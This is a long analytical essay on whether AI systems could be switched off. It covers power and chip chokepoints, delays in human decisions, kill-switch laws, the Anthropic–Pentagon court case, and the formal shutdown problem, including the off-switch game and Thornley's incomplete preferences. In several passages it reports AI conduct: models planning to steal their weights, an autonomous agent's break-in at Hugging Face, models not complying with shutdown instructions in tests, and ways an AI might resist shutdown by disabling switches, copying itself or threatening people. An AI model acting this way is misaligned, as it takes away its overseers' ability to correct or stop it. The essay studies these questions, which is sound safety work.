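These findings count against switchability in the worst case, but Vermeer assumes a rogue AI that can survive without human maintainers, which no AI system can do at present. That assumption removes one premise of the argument from physical dependence, that AI needs people to make repairs. Vermeer also deliberately leaves out local measures such as power cuts, noting only that if officials can identify specific targets, cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than setting off a pulse.

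### Electricity as a safety lever

Colgan and colleagues consider a case that Vermeer leaves out, a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They think a power cut would be most useful there, but they call it a weak backstop because of the generators and the law. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), an article on their paper, notes that a court order might take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

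Others would use the electricity supply before anything goes wrong, by having governments attach safety conditions to large grid connections. For example, the operator might have to disclose what kind of AI work the site will do, keep that work separate from services for hospitals and banks, and prove that staff can shut it down even on generator power. The last condition would deal with the main weakness of a grid cut, which is that backup generators can keep the site running.

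Hydro-Québec, the province's electricity company, provides a precedent for treating one kind of computing differently. To protect the grid, it can make cryptocurrency miners reduce their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Two hours would be too long in an AI emergency, since a model's weights could leave the site sooner, even over a slow link.

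Control over grid connections gives strong leverage over builders who badly need the grid. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* says a skilled builder can finish a data centre in under a year, but building new power generation for it could take a decade. An operator with chips waiting in a finished building would probably accept quite strict conditions in return for a connection. But many builders are already promising to generate their own power, and strict conditions would give them another reason to do so. The rules would then have to cover private power plants as well, and they still wouldn't affect a ten-kilowatt server in an office.

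In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) suggests mechanical circuit breakers, not connected to the internet, that would automatically shut down AI by cutting the power to the internet. A breaker that isn't online is hard to hack. But an ordinary breaker trips when the current is too high, and a dangerous AI may draw the same current as a harmless one. Someone or something else would have to detect the danger and trip the breaker, and the AI could deceive whoever is watching it. A false alarm would also turn off much of what people depend on.

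### Scarce chips in few places

A supporter of the argument can accept all this and reply that the main worry is the most capable models, not a copy on one server. Those models need large numbers of advanced chips, almost all of which are made in Taiwan and end up in a few countries. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that, among the AI supercomputers it had data on, about three quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The two governments acting together could therefore shut down most of that computing power.

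How far the reply holds in 2026 depends on who has the weights and on what the system is doing.

| System | Can one body stop every copy? |
|---|---|
| A frontier model in training | Yes, the developer or the operators of its sites |
| A closed model that a company runs for its users | Yes, the developer and its cloud providers, if nobody has stolen the weights |
| A closed model on a customer's own machines | The customer can, but the developer may not be able to |
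| An open-weight model | No |

The reply is most convincing for training. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks or months, so shutting down the site stops the training, and resuming it elsewhere would require another site of similar size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes using this dependence to halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. That is more achievable than stopping every copy of an existing model.

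For the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the reply depends on keeping the weights secret. These companies need enormous numbers of chips because they have so many users, but a single copy of a model needs only a tiny fraction of them. The companies don't publish the size of their models, but even if a copy needed ten servers, it would draw only about 100 kilowatts.

The number of chips limits what escaped or stolen copies could do. If the authorities shut down a gigawatt site and 1,000 servers elsewhere kept running, the system would lose about 99 percent of its computing power. It could run far fewer agents at once and could hardly train a successor. That might defeat a plan that needs many agents, but it would help less against a break-in that a few could manage, since one server can run several agents at the same time.

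The protection from scarcity is also temporary. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that only a few companies' data centres can provide today may be available next year to anyone with a suitable server.

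## Whether people would switch an AI system off in time

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because its staff could not work out how to stop their software. They had installed new code on seven of eight servers, and old code on the eighth flooded the stock market with unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened. The firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. While searching for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which increased the losses.

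Knight could have cut the power to its servers at any moment, but people did not stop the software in time. A company that runs a closed AI model is in a similar position, since it can stop every copy as long as nobody has stolen the weights. Whether it would do so depends on someone noticing the danger early enough, having the authority to act and accepting the consequences of a shutdown.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

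People who write about AI safety sometimes call this problem "un-unpluggability". Six properties contribute to it, and all of them also occur outside AI.

| Property | How it prevents a stop | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The harm comes before people can react | Knight's 45 minutes |
| Concealment | People cannot see the danger, or how powerful the system has become | Volkswagen's software, which hid diesel emissions from regulators for years |
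| Redundancy | The system keeps running when one part stops | The internet, which routes traffic around a broken link |
| Dependence | A stop harms people who rely on the system | Banks that governments rescued in 2008 |
| Defence | The system, or someone who profits from it, can fight back | Tobacco companies' long campaign against smoking laws |
| Spread | The system multiplies faster than people can remove it | Cane toads in Australia |

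Redundancy and spread make it hard to reach every copy of an AI system. The other four factors can prevent a shutdown even if there is only one copy and everyone knows where it is.

An AI system can have most of these properties without wanting to survive. Companies deliberately build in speed and redundancy because customers pay for fast answers and a service that never fails. Customers then come to depend on a useful product.

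### Noticing the danger

The companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that operators would notice the danger too late, because an AI smarter than people would have good reason to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time anyone saw the attempt, the AI might already be running on stolen computers or in a country that refused to turn it off.

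Operators can also be too slow to switch off a system that hides nothing. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has given its staff 30 minutes to clear an alarm. This is a sensible default, because uncertainty leads to a pause. Thirty minutes is short enough to stop a long break-in, but a model's weights can leave a data centre in less time unless something else limits what can be sent out.

According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the break-in became public when its victim, Hugging Face, announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and the agent turned out to combine OpenAI's GPT with a model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI may have known about the attack before the announcement, but people outside the two companies could not have demanded a stop until then.

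People may also see a warning and explain it away. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that companies have repeatedly observed models planning to steal their own weights and have found a reason to dismiss each incident, either that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived to count.

Those reasons may well have been correct, since a failed escape in an artificial test is weak grounds for closing a service that millions of people use. But a company could give the same reasons for ignoring the last warning before a real escape. It can guard against this by writing down beforehand which test results would make it stop. The leading developers have published policies of roughly this kind since 2023, but each company writes its own and can revise it when a result is inconvenient.

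### Whether companies turn off their revenue

If Anyone Builds It also argues that companies are reluctant to switch off what earns them money. The obvious reply is that they have withdrawn or restricted models several times:

- In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. It began to restore the previous version three days later.
- In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI suspended the written replies of its chatbot Grok on X after it had praised Hitler.
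- In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image tool, which people were using to undress women and children in photographs.
- In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer.

These cases show that companies do sometimes switch AI systems off, but most of the decisions were easy. Anyone could see what Grok was writing. OpenAI could return users to the previous version of GPT-4o with little loss of service. Before releasing the new version, OpenAI had heard from some of its expert testers that the model felt slightly off. It went ahead because its measurements looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, and it later called this a mistake.

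The Grok case of 2026 supports the argument about revenue more directly. After more than a week of protests, xAI first limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and several days passed before the company stopped the tool from undressing real people in images.

The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos was the most expensive, and it followed a US government order. Roll Call reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that let people use it to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded with export controls. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals anywhere from using the models but did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so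 it cut off everyone. Fortune's Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that it did so late the same day.

The department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access on 1 July, according to its notice, quoted by Willison (2026). A leading company had therefore kept its best products offline for more than two weeks. This is good evidence that a developer can stop a closed model quickly when a government insists. It doesn't show what the same company would do if the only warning were an ambiguous result from its own laboratory and a competitor were about to release a similar model.

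### What a stop costs other people

Users may resist the withdrawal of an AI system even when their lives or income don't depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that they had lost a friend, and the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

Suppose fifty hospitals use one model to read scans, check prescriptions and assign beds. The developer receives a warning that the model may be passing passwords to criminals. If the warning is true, attacks on the model's other users will kill 200 people. If the developer switches the model off while investigating, delays in treatment will kill two patients.

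Let *C* be the number of deaths the stop causes, *H* the number it prevents if the warning is true, and *p* the probability that the warning is true. On average, the stop saves lives only if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, so *p* must be greater than *C*/*H*. Here *C*/*H* is 2/200, or 1 percent.

Two years later the hospitals have let most of their radiologists go, and the younger doctors have never checked a prescription without the model. Switching it off would now kill 20 patients, so a warning must have at least a 10 percent chance of being true to justify doing so. At the beginning, a 5 percent chance would have been enough. The model and the danger haven't changed, but people have less control over the model because the harm from switching it off has become harder to accept.

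The developer may well hesitate above 10 percent too. The 20 patients would die in particular hospitals after a decision that someone signed, and their families could sue. Nobody knows who the other 200 would be until an attack happens. The hospitals also have good reason to ask for an exemption, as does every other customer whose work is important.

If a payment company's fraud-screening model suddenly stopped, the company would have to either decline all the card payments it couldn't check, leaving people unable to buy food or petrol, or approve them all and let the fraud through. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after little more than an hour, but many customers needed days to recover. A company could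 warn its customers before deliberately switching off an AI system, but the shutdown could be just as disruptive if they had nothing to switch to.

Customers can reduce the harm from a stop by keeping an alternative. If the hospitals retained some radiologists and practised working without the model, a stop might kill four patients rather than 20, and the threshold would fall to 2 percent. But they would have to pay for this every year, and it would seem wasteful until they needed it. A second model is cheaper than a second set of staff, but it would help little if it came from the same developer and the order covered both.

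### Who may order a stop

The people at Knight who might have read the emails could not necessarily halt trading. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants to settle in advance who can stop an AI model. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October post in which he called for an "emergency brake" that would let an authorized person stop a model at any time, even halfway through a job.

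Nadella compares advanced models to powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence without being malicious. Companies limit such employees' privileges and keep records of what they do, and Nadella would do the same with models. The controls would sit outside the model, so that they still work if it misbehaves. No model should check its own work, and no important outcome should depend on only one model. That last principle addresses the hospitals' problem, because a company will stop a model more readily if it has something to fall back on.

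This is good advice for a company that uses somebody else's model, and it suits Microsoft, which sells software for managing AI. But it leaves open who the authorised person is. A night-shift technician could act fastest but might not dare to shut down the main system of fifty hospitals, while a chief executive would have the authority but might be asleep. Stopping a model mid-task can also do damage. A model transferring money might have debited one account but not yet credited the other, so the software around it has to be able to complete or reverse the transfer.

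Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can use a stop button or a similar procedure to bring them to a halt "in a safe state". Overseers must also be aware of automation bias. Article 26 obliges the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not require a stop button for autonomous weapons. Article 14 covers particular systems in particular uses, so a hospital's overseer can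 stop the software that reads its scans but cannot stop the same model elsewhere. For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

No US law guarantees that a developer can shut its model down, as the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Roll Call. The June export controls acted as a stop order only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities. A company that verified nationality could have complied and kept serving Americans. Members of Congress have proposed several powers that are more direct. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most recent bills, none of which had become law by early December.

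| Proposal | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill switch" bill (Lieu and Moran, July) | Department of Homeland Security | Order a company to shut down or limit its model in emergencies, including a loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Withhold the approval that advanced models would need before release |
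| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, discussion draft) | The Secretary of Commerce | Block a release and issue emergency halting orders |

The power to block a release can stop a model before anyone depends on it, when stopping it is least disruptive. It doesn't help if the danger appears later, or if the model does harm inside the company before release, as OpenAI's did. The SAFE AI Act addresses harm before release by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but point out that, apart from the emergency orders, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

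The kill switch bill deals most directly with stopping a running model. It would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for a company without a working switch and up to $20 million a day for one that disobeyed a shutdown order. These fines may be too small. A model that earns $40 billion a year brings in about $110 million a day, so if the fine were the only penalty, the company would lose less by paying it than by obeying.

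Other drafts are less ambitious. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined a power to block models and a duty of care for AI companies with a clause overriding state AI laws. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this draft might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. A law that defines when the government may intervene implies that it may not intervene in other cases, whereas in June the Commerce Department acted under a general power that was not written for this purpose.

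### Anthropic and the Pentagon

These proposals assume that it is safer if a developer can stop its model. In 2026 the Pentagon took the opposite view in the case of Anthropic and its model Claude.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted assurances on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also thought AI made forms of surveillance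 possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. If Anthropic didn't accept the new terms within three days, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might expose the armed forces to sabotage or spying, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that the Pentagon couldn't do without it.

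Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's reasons come mostly from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Besides the refusal itself, Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

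The worry is reasonable in principle. If soldiers rely on a model during an operation, a supplier who disapproves or an enemy who breaks into the supplier's systems could endanger them by turning it off. Designers of loitering munitions encrypt the abort command for the same reason.

But Anthropic had no such switch. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company could not intervene in the military version of Claude or see how the armed forces used it. Its two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model.

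Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against courts interfering in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

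The final rulings differed too. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk as defined in the law the Pentagon had used. She pointed out that immediately after the designation the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic and telling it "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

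On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It read a 2018 procurement security law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to stop it from working, whatever their motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". On the missing kill switch, it reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new model, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one for ever.

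Bot Mutiny notes that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other, narrower definition, so the two decisions are compatible on that point, but they conflict over free speech. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals court majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in the 2018 law means something deliberately subversive and does not cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her warning is persuasive because the majority's argument about training applies to every company that develops a model. If they can all shape the next version, Anthropic differed from the others mainly in refusing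 the Secretary's demands.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the designation stands in the meantime. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

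Who should be able to switch an AI system off depends on the danger in question. If Claude malfunctioned during an operation, the Pentagon could stop using it, so the armed forces at least could do what Nadella recommends. If the Pentagon used Claude for an autonomous attack that the model could not carry out reliably, the only outside check was a contract clause, and the government treated the company's insistence on that clause as a threat to national security. The Pentagon has its own rules on autonomous weapons, in Directive 3000.09, but it is also the body that interprets them.

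The kill switch bill, by contrast, would require developers to be able to shut down their models. Unless its rules exempted military versions, a company that kept this ability could lose its defence contracts, and giving it up could bring a daily fine. Leaving the switch with the military, as Anthropic did, avoids the loss of contracts. But a developer that later discovered a hidden fault in the model could only warn the Pentagon and hope that it acted.

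## Whether an AI system would accept being switched off

An attempt to switch off an AI system can fail because nobody can reach every copy, because people wait too long, or because the system resists. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley lists ways a future AI agent might resist: disabling its off switch, making promises or threats, copying itself to new servers, or blocking people's access to its power source.

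### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

The usual argument that an AI system would resist being switched off is that it can't achieve its goal while it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", though the argument doesn't assume that the system fears death. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to preserve themselves, among other tendencies, "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It plays no chess while it is off, so it should try to keep people from turning it off.

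On this argument, a machine with a harmless goal, such as playing chess or fetching coffee, could still resist its owners. Staying on is useful for almost any goal, much as money is useful to people with very different plans.

Alexander Turner and colleagues put the argument in mathematical terms in 2021, roughly by counting goals. Suppose a machine can reach any of three outcomes if it stays on and only one if someone switches it off. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the four highest, the machine does best by staying on under three goals in four. If it can reach a thousand outcomes while running, the same is true under nearly all goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that such a count is little help in predicting how a particular machine will behave. That seems right, since developers don't pick goals at random. The paper also argues that feasible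 technical fixes could remove the threat.

Thorstad (2026) makes a different objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A machine may have several goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against resisting shutdown. So even if staying on helps with one goal, it may not help with all of them together. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so a machine with such goals would have a reason to accept shutdown if its own actions were about to cause one.

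Present AI models may not pursue goals in the way the argument requires. Even real chess programs don't behave like Omohundro's machine, because they only search through board positions, which don't include the off switch. To have a reason to protect the switch, a system needs a goal that depends on events in the world, some understanding that people can turn it off, and the ability to plan around that. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token, and that calculation doesn't require it to rank possible futures by a single goal. But companies now train models to complete long tasks as agents, which brings them closer to the kind of system Omohundro had in mind. According to Thorstad's review, tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some leading models did not always comply with shutdown instructions, and that clearer instructions made a large difference.

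### The off-switch game

If a goal can give a machine a reason to resist, perhaps a different goal can give it a reason not to. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this possibility with a simple game between a human and a machine. The machine is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, which may be negative. Its aim is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know *U*. It moves first and has three options:

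- Act at once and bypass the human, which is worth *U*.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer: announce the action, leave the off switch working, and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the machine off.

A perfectly rational human who knows *U* allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch otherwise, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average. Without the human's help, the machine can only choose between acting and switching itself off based on which has the higher expected value, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). Deferring is never worth less than this, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0.

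Suppose an assistant is about to book a non-refundable holiday. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the owner will love the trip (utility *U* = +10) and a 40 percent chance that the owner can't go (*U* = −10). Booking at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the assistant defers, the owner will allow the booking if they would love the trip and stop it if they can't go, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A machine that serves its owner therefore gains 4 by letting the owner switch it off.

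The game's rules allow the machine to disable the switch. It leaves the switch working because a press tells it something about what the human wants. A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, would not, because it stops good and bad plans alike. If a random event stopped half of all bookings, deferring would be worth only 1, and the assistant would do better to book at once.

People make mistakes, too. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether by blocking a good trip or allowing a bad one, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. Ignoring the owner is worth 2, so deferring serves the owner better only while *e* is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the child a working off switch would be reckless, because a toddler can't judge whether something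 is wrong with the driving.

The type of mistake also matters. An owner who stops only one bad trip in five but never blocks a good one is still worth consulting, because deferring is worth 2.8. An owner who rejects every fifth trip without looking reduces the value to 1.6. The original paper modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called that assumption unrealistic in most cases and worked out what the machine would do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

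The game proves that a machine can pursue a goal competently and still have a reason to keep its off switch, so Omohundro's argument does not apply to every goal. But the proof assumes that the machine already aims to do what the human wants. A chess machine that is unsure how to win gains nothing from a human's opinion on whether it should be playing. Developers would first have to build a machine with that aim, and the game does not show how to do this.

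It also assumes that waiting does no harm and that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the second assumption and finds that a machine may then do best to avoid shutdown, even when it is helping a perfectly rational human. For example, a machine might be deleting infected files while its owner sees only that files are disappearing. The owner would reasonably switch it off, but a machine that had detected the virus might serve the owner better by preventing the shutdown.

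### What happens when the machine is confident

The machine defers because it is uncertain, so it has less reason to defer as it learns. In the holiday example, let *p* be the probability that the trip is good and *e* the probability that the human is wrong. Booking at once is worth 20*p* − 10, and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. When *p* is above one half, deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the machine thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

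| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Value of deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time | Machine defers if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | Never defers to a fallible human |

A human reviewer who errs 5 percent of the time is much better than most participants in the experiments on automation bias. Yet a machine that was 99 percent confident would bypass that reviewer.

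This is a problem when the machine's confidence is unjustified. Suppose it is 99 percent confident that each action in a class is good, when only 60 percent are. It expects each action to be worth 9.8 to the human, but the average is 2. If it had left the switch working, the average would have been 5.5, even with the same fallible human in charge of it. People most need an off switch when a machine is confident and wrong, but in this game such a machine has no incentive to leave the switch working. Ryan Carey made a similar criticism in 2018, showing that programmers' mistakes in specifying what a machine should value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

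Designers could try to keep the machine less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this leads it to make worse choices, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among. They also point out that in their model, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about *U*. If the machine could learn about *U* another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

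### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley looks for a solution that doesn't depend on the machine being uncertain about what people want. Thorstad summarises the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that did nothing would easily meet the first two requirements, so the difficulty is combining them with the third.

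Thornley proves that it is hard to get an agent to accept being switched off if it satisfies six conditions, most of them standard requirements of consistent choice. One is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If an agent that meets all six conditions prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the shutdown button, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will try to get someone to press the button.

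The theorem applies only if the agent has a preference one way or the other. Thornley therefore proposes to train agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which shutdown comes at the same time. Such an agent would rather earn £10 than £9 before a shutdown at two o'clock, but would have no preference between being shut down at one o'clock and at two o'clock.

Suppose an agent earns its owner £5 an hour. There is a 50 percent chance that the owner will switch it off after one hour, and otherwise it runs for two. The agent can reduce that chance to 10 percent by spending £1 to interfere with the off button. An ordinary agent that maximises expected earnings will interfere, because it expects £8.50 if it does and £7.50 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each running time. Interfering leaves £4 instead of £5 if it runs for one hour, and £9 instead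 of £10 if it runs for two. Interfering is worse in both cases, so the agent doesn't spend the £1.

Thornley wants such an agent to have no preference about when it is shut down, even if it is offered a small bonus for staying on. People often call this indifference, but an exactly indifferent agent would resist shutdown to get the bonus. Someone exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra £100, whereas someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music still can't when one of them pays £100 more. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues had tried to make an agent indifferent by adjusting its goal. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares's group could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

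Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to do so effectively while choosing roughly at random between longer and shorter runs. They are far simpler than a model that runs a company's computers. The lack of preference could also be inconvenient, because if the designers count a breakdown as a shutdown, the agent would give up nothing to avoid one.

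*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines such gaps in preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. In the paper's setup, a human sends the machine a ranking of possible actions and a command on whether to shut down. The machine's preferences about one must not depend on its preferences about the other.

Thorstad suspects that a simpler kind of preference might be enough, and gives the example of a dog that drops something disgusting when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but apparently also prefers to drop it if its owner asks. An AI agent might likewise prefer to keep working unless someone tells it to stop. This avoids one of Thornley's six conditions, that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button and not about the interference itself. But it may not stop the agent from avoiding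 the request, just as a dog that knows the command may learn to eat where its owner can't see it.

Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions proposed so far considerably reduce a model's performance, so developers need better evidence of the danger before they can judge whether that loss is justified.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has written acceptance of shutdown into draft rules for its models. Microsoft AI opened the draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, to public consultation in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts for future models. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must consider any violation of the code a failure.

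The rule about failure addresses Omohundro's argument, because a chess machine would gain nothing by resisting shutdown if it counted every game as lost once it had resisted.

The code is also stricter than the off-switch game because it makes no exception for a machine that is confident the human is wrong. In the holiday example, suppose an assistant is 99 percent confident in its plans but lets an owner who errs 5 percent of the time decide whether to switch it off. The assistant loses 0.4 per decision if its confidence is justified, but gains 3.5 per decision if only 60 percent of its plans are good. With these numbers, the strict rule is worthwhile if the chance that the confidence is misplaced is more than about one in ten.

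A written rule works only if training makes the models follow it. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether models trained on it would accept a shutdown they had calculated to be a mistake.
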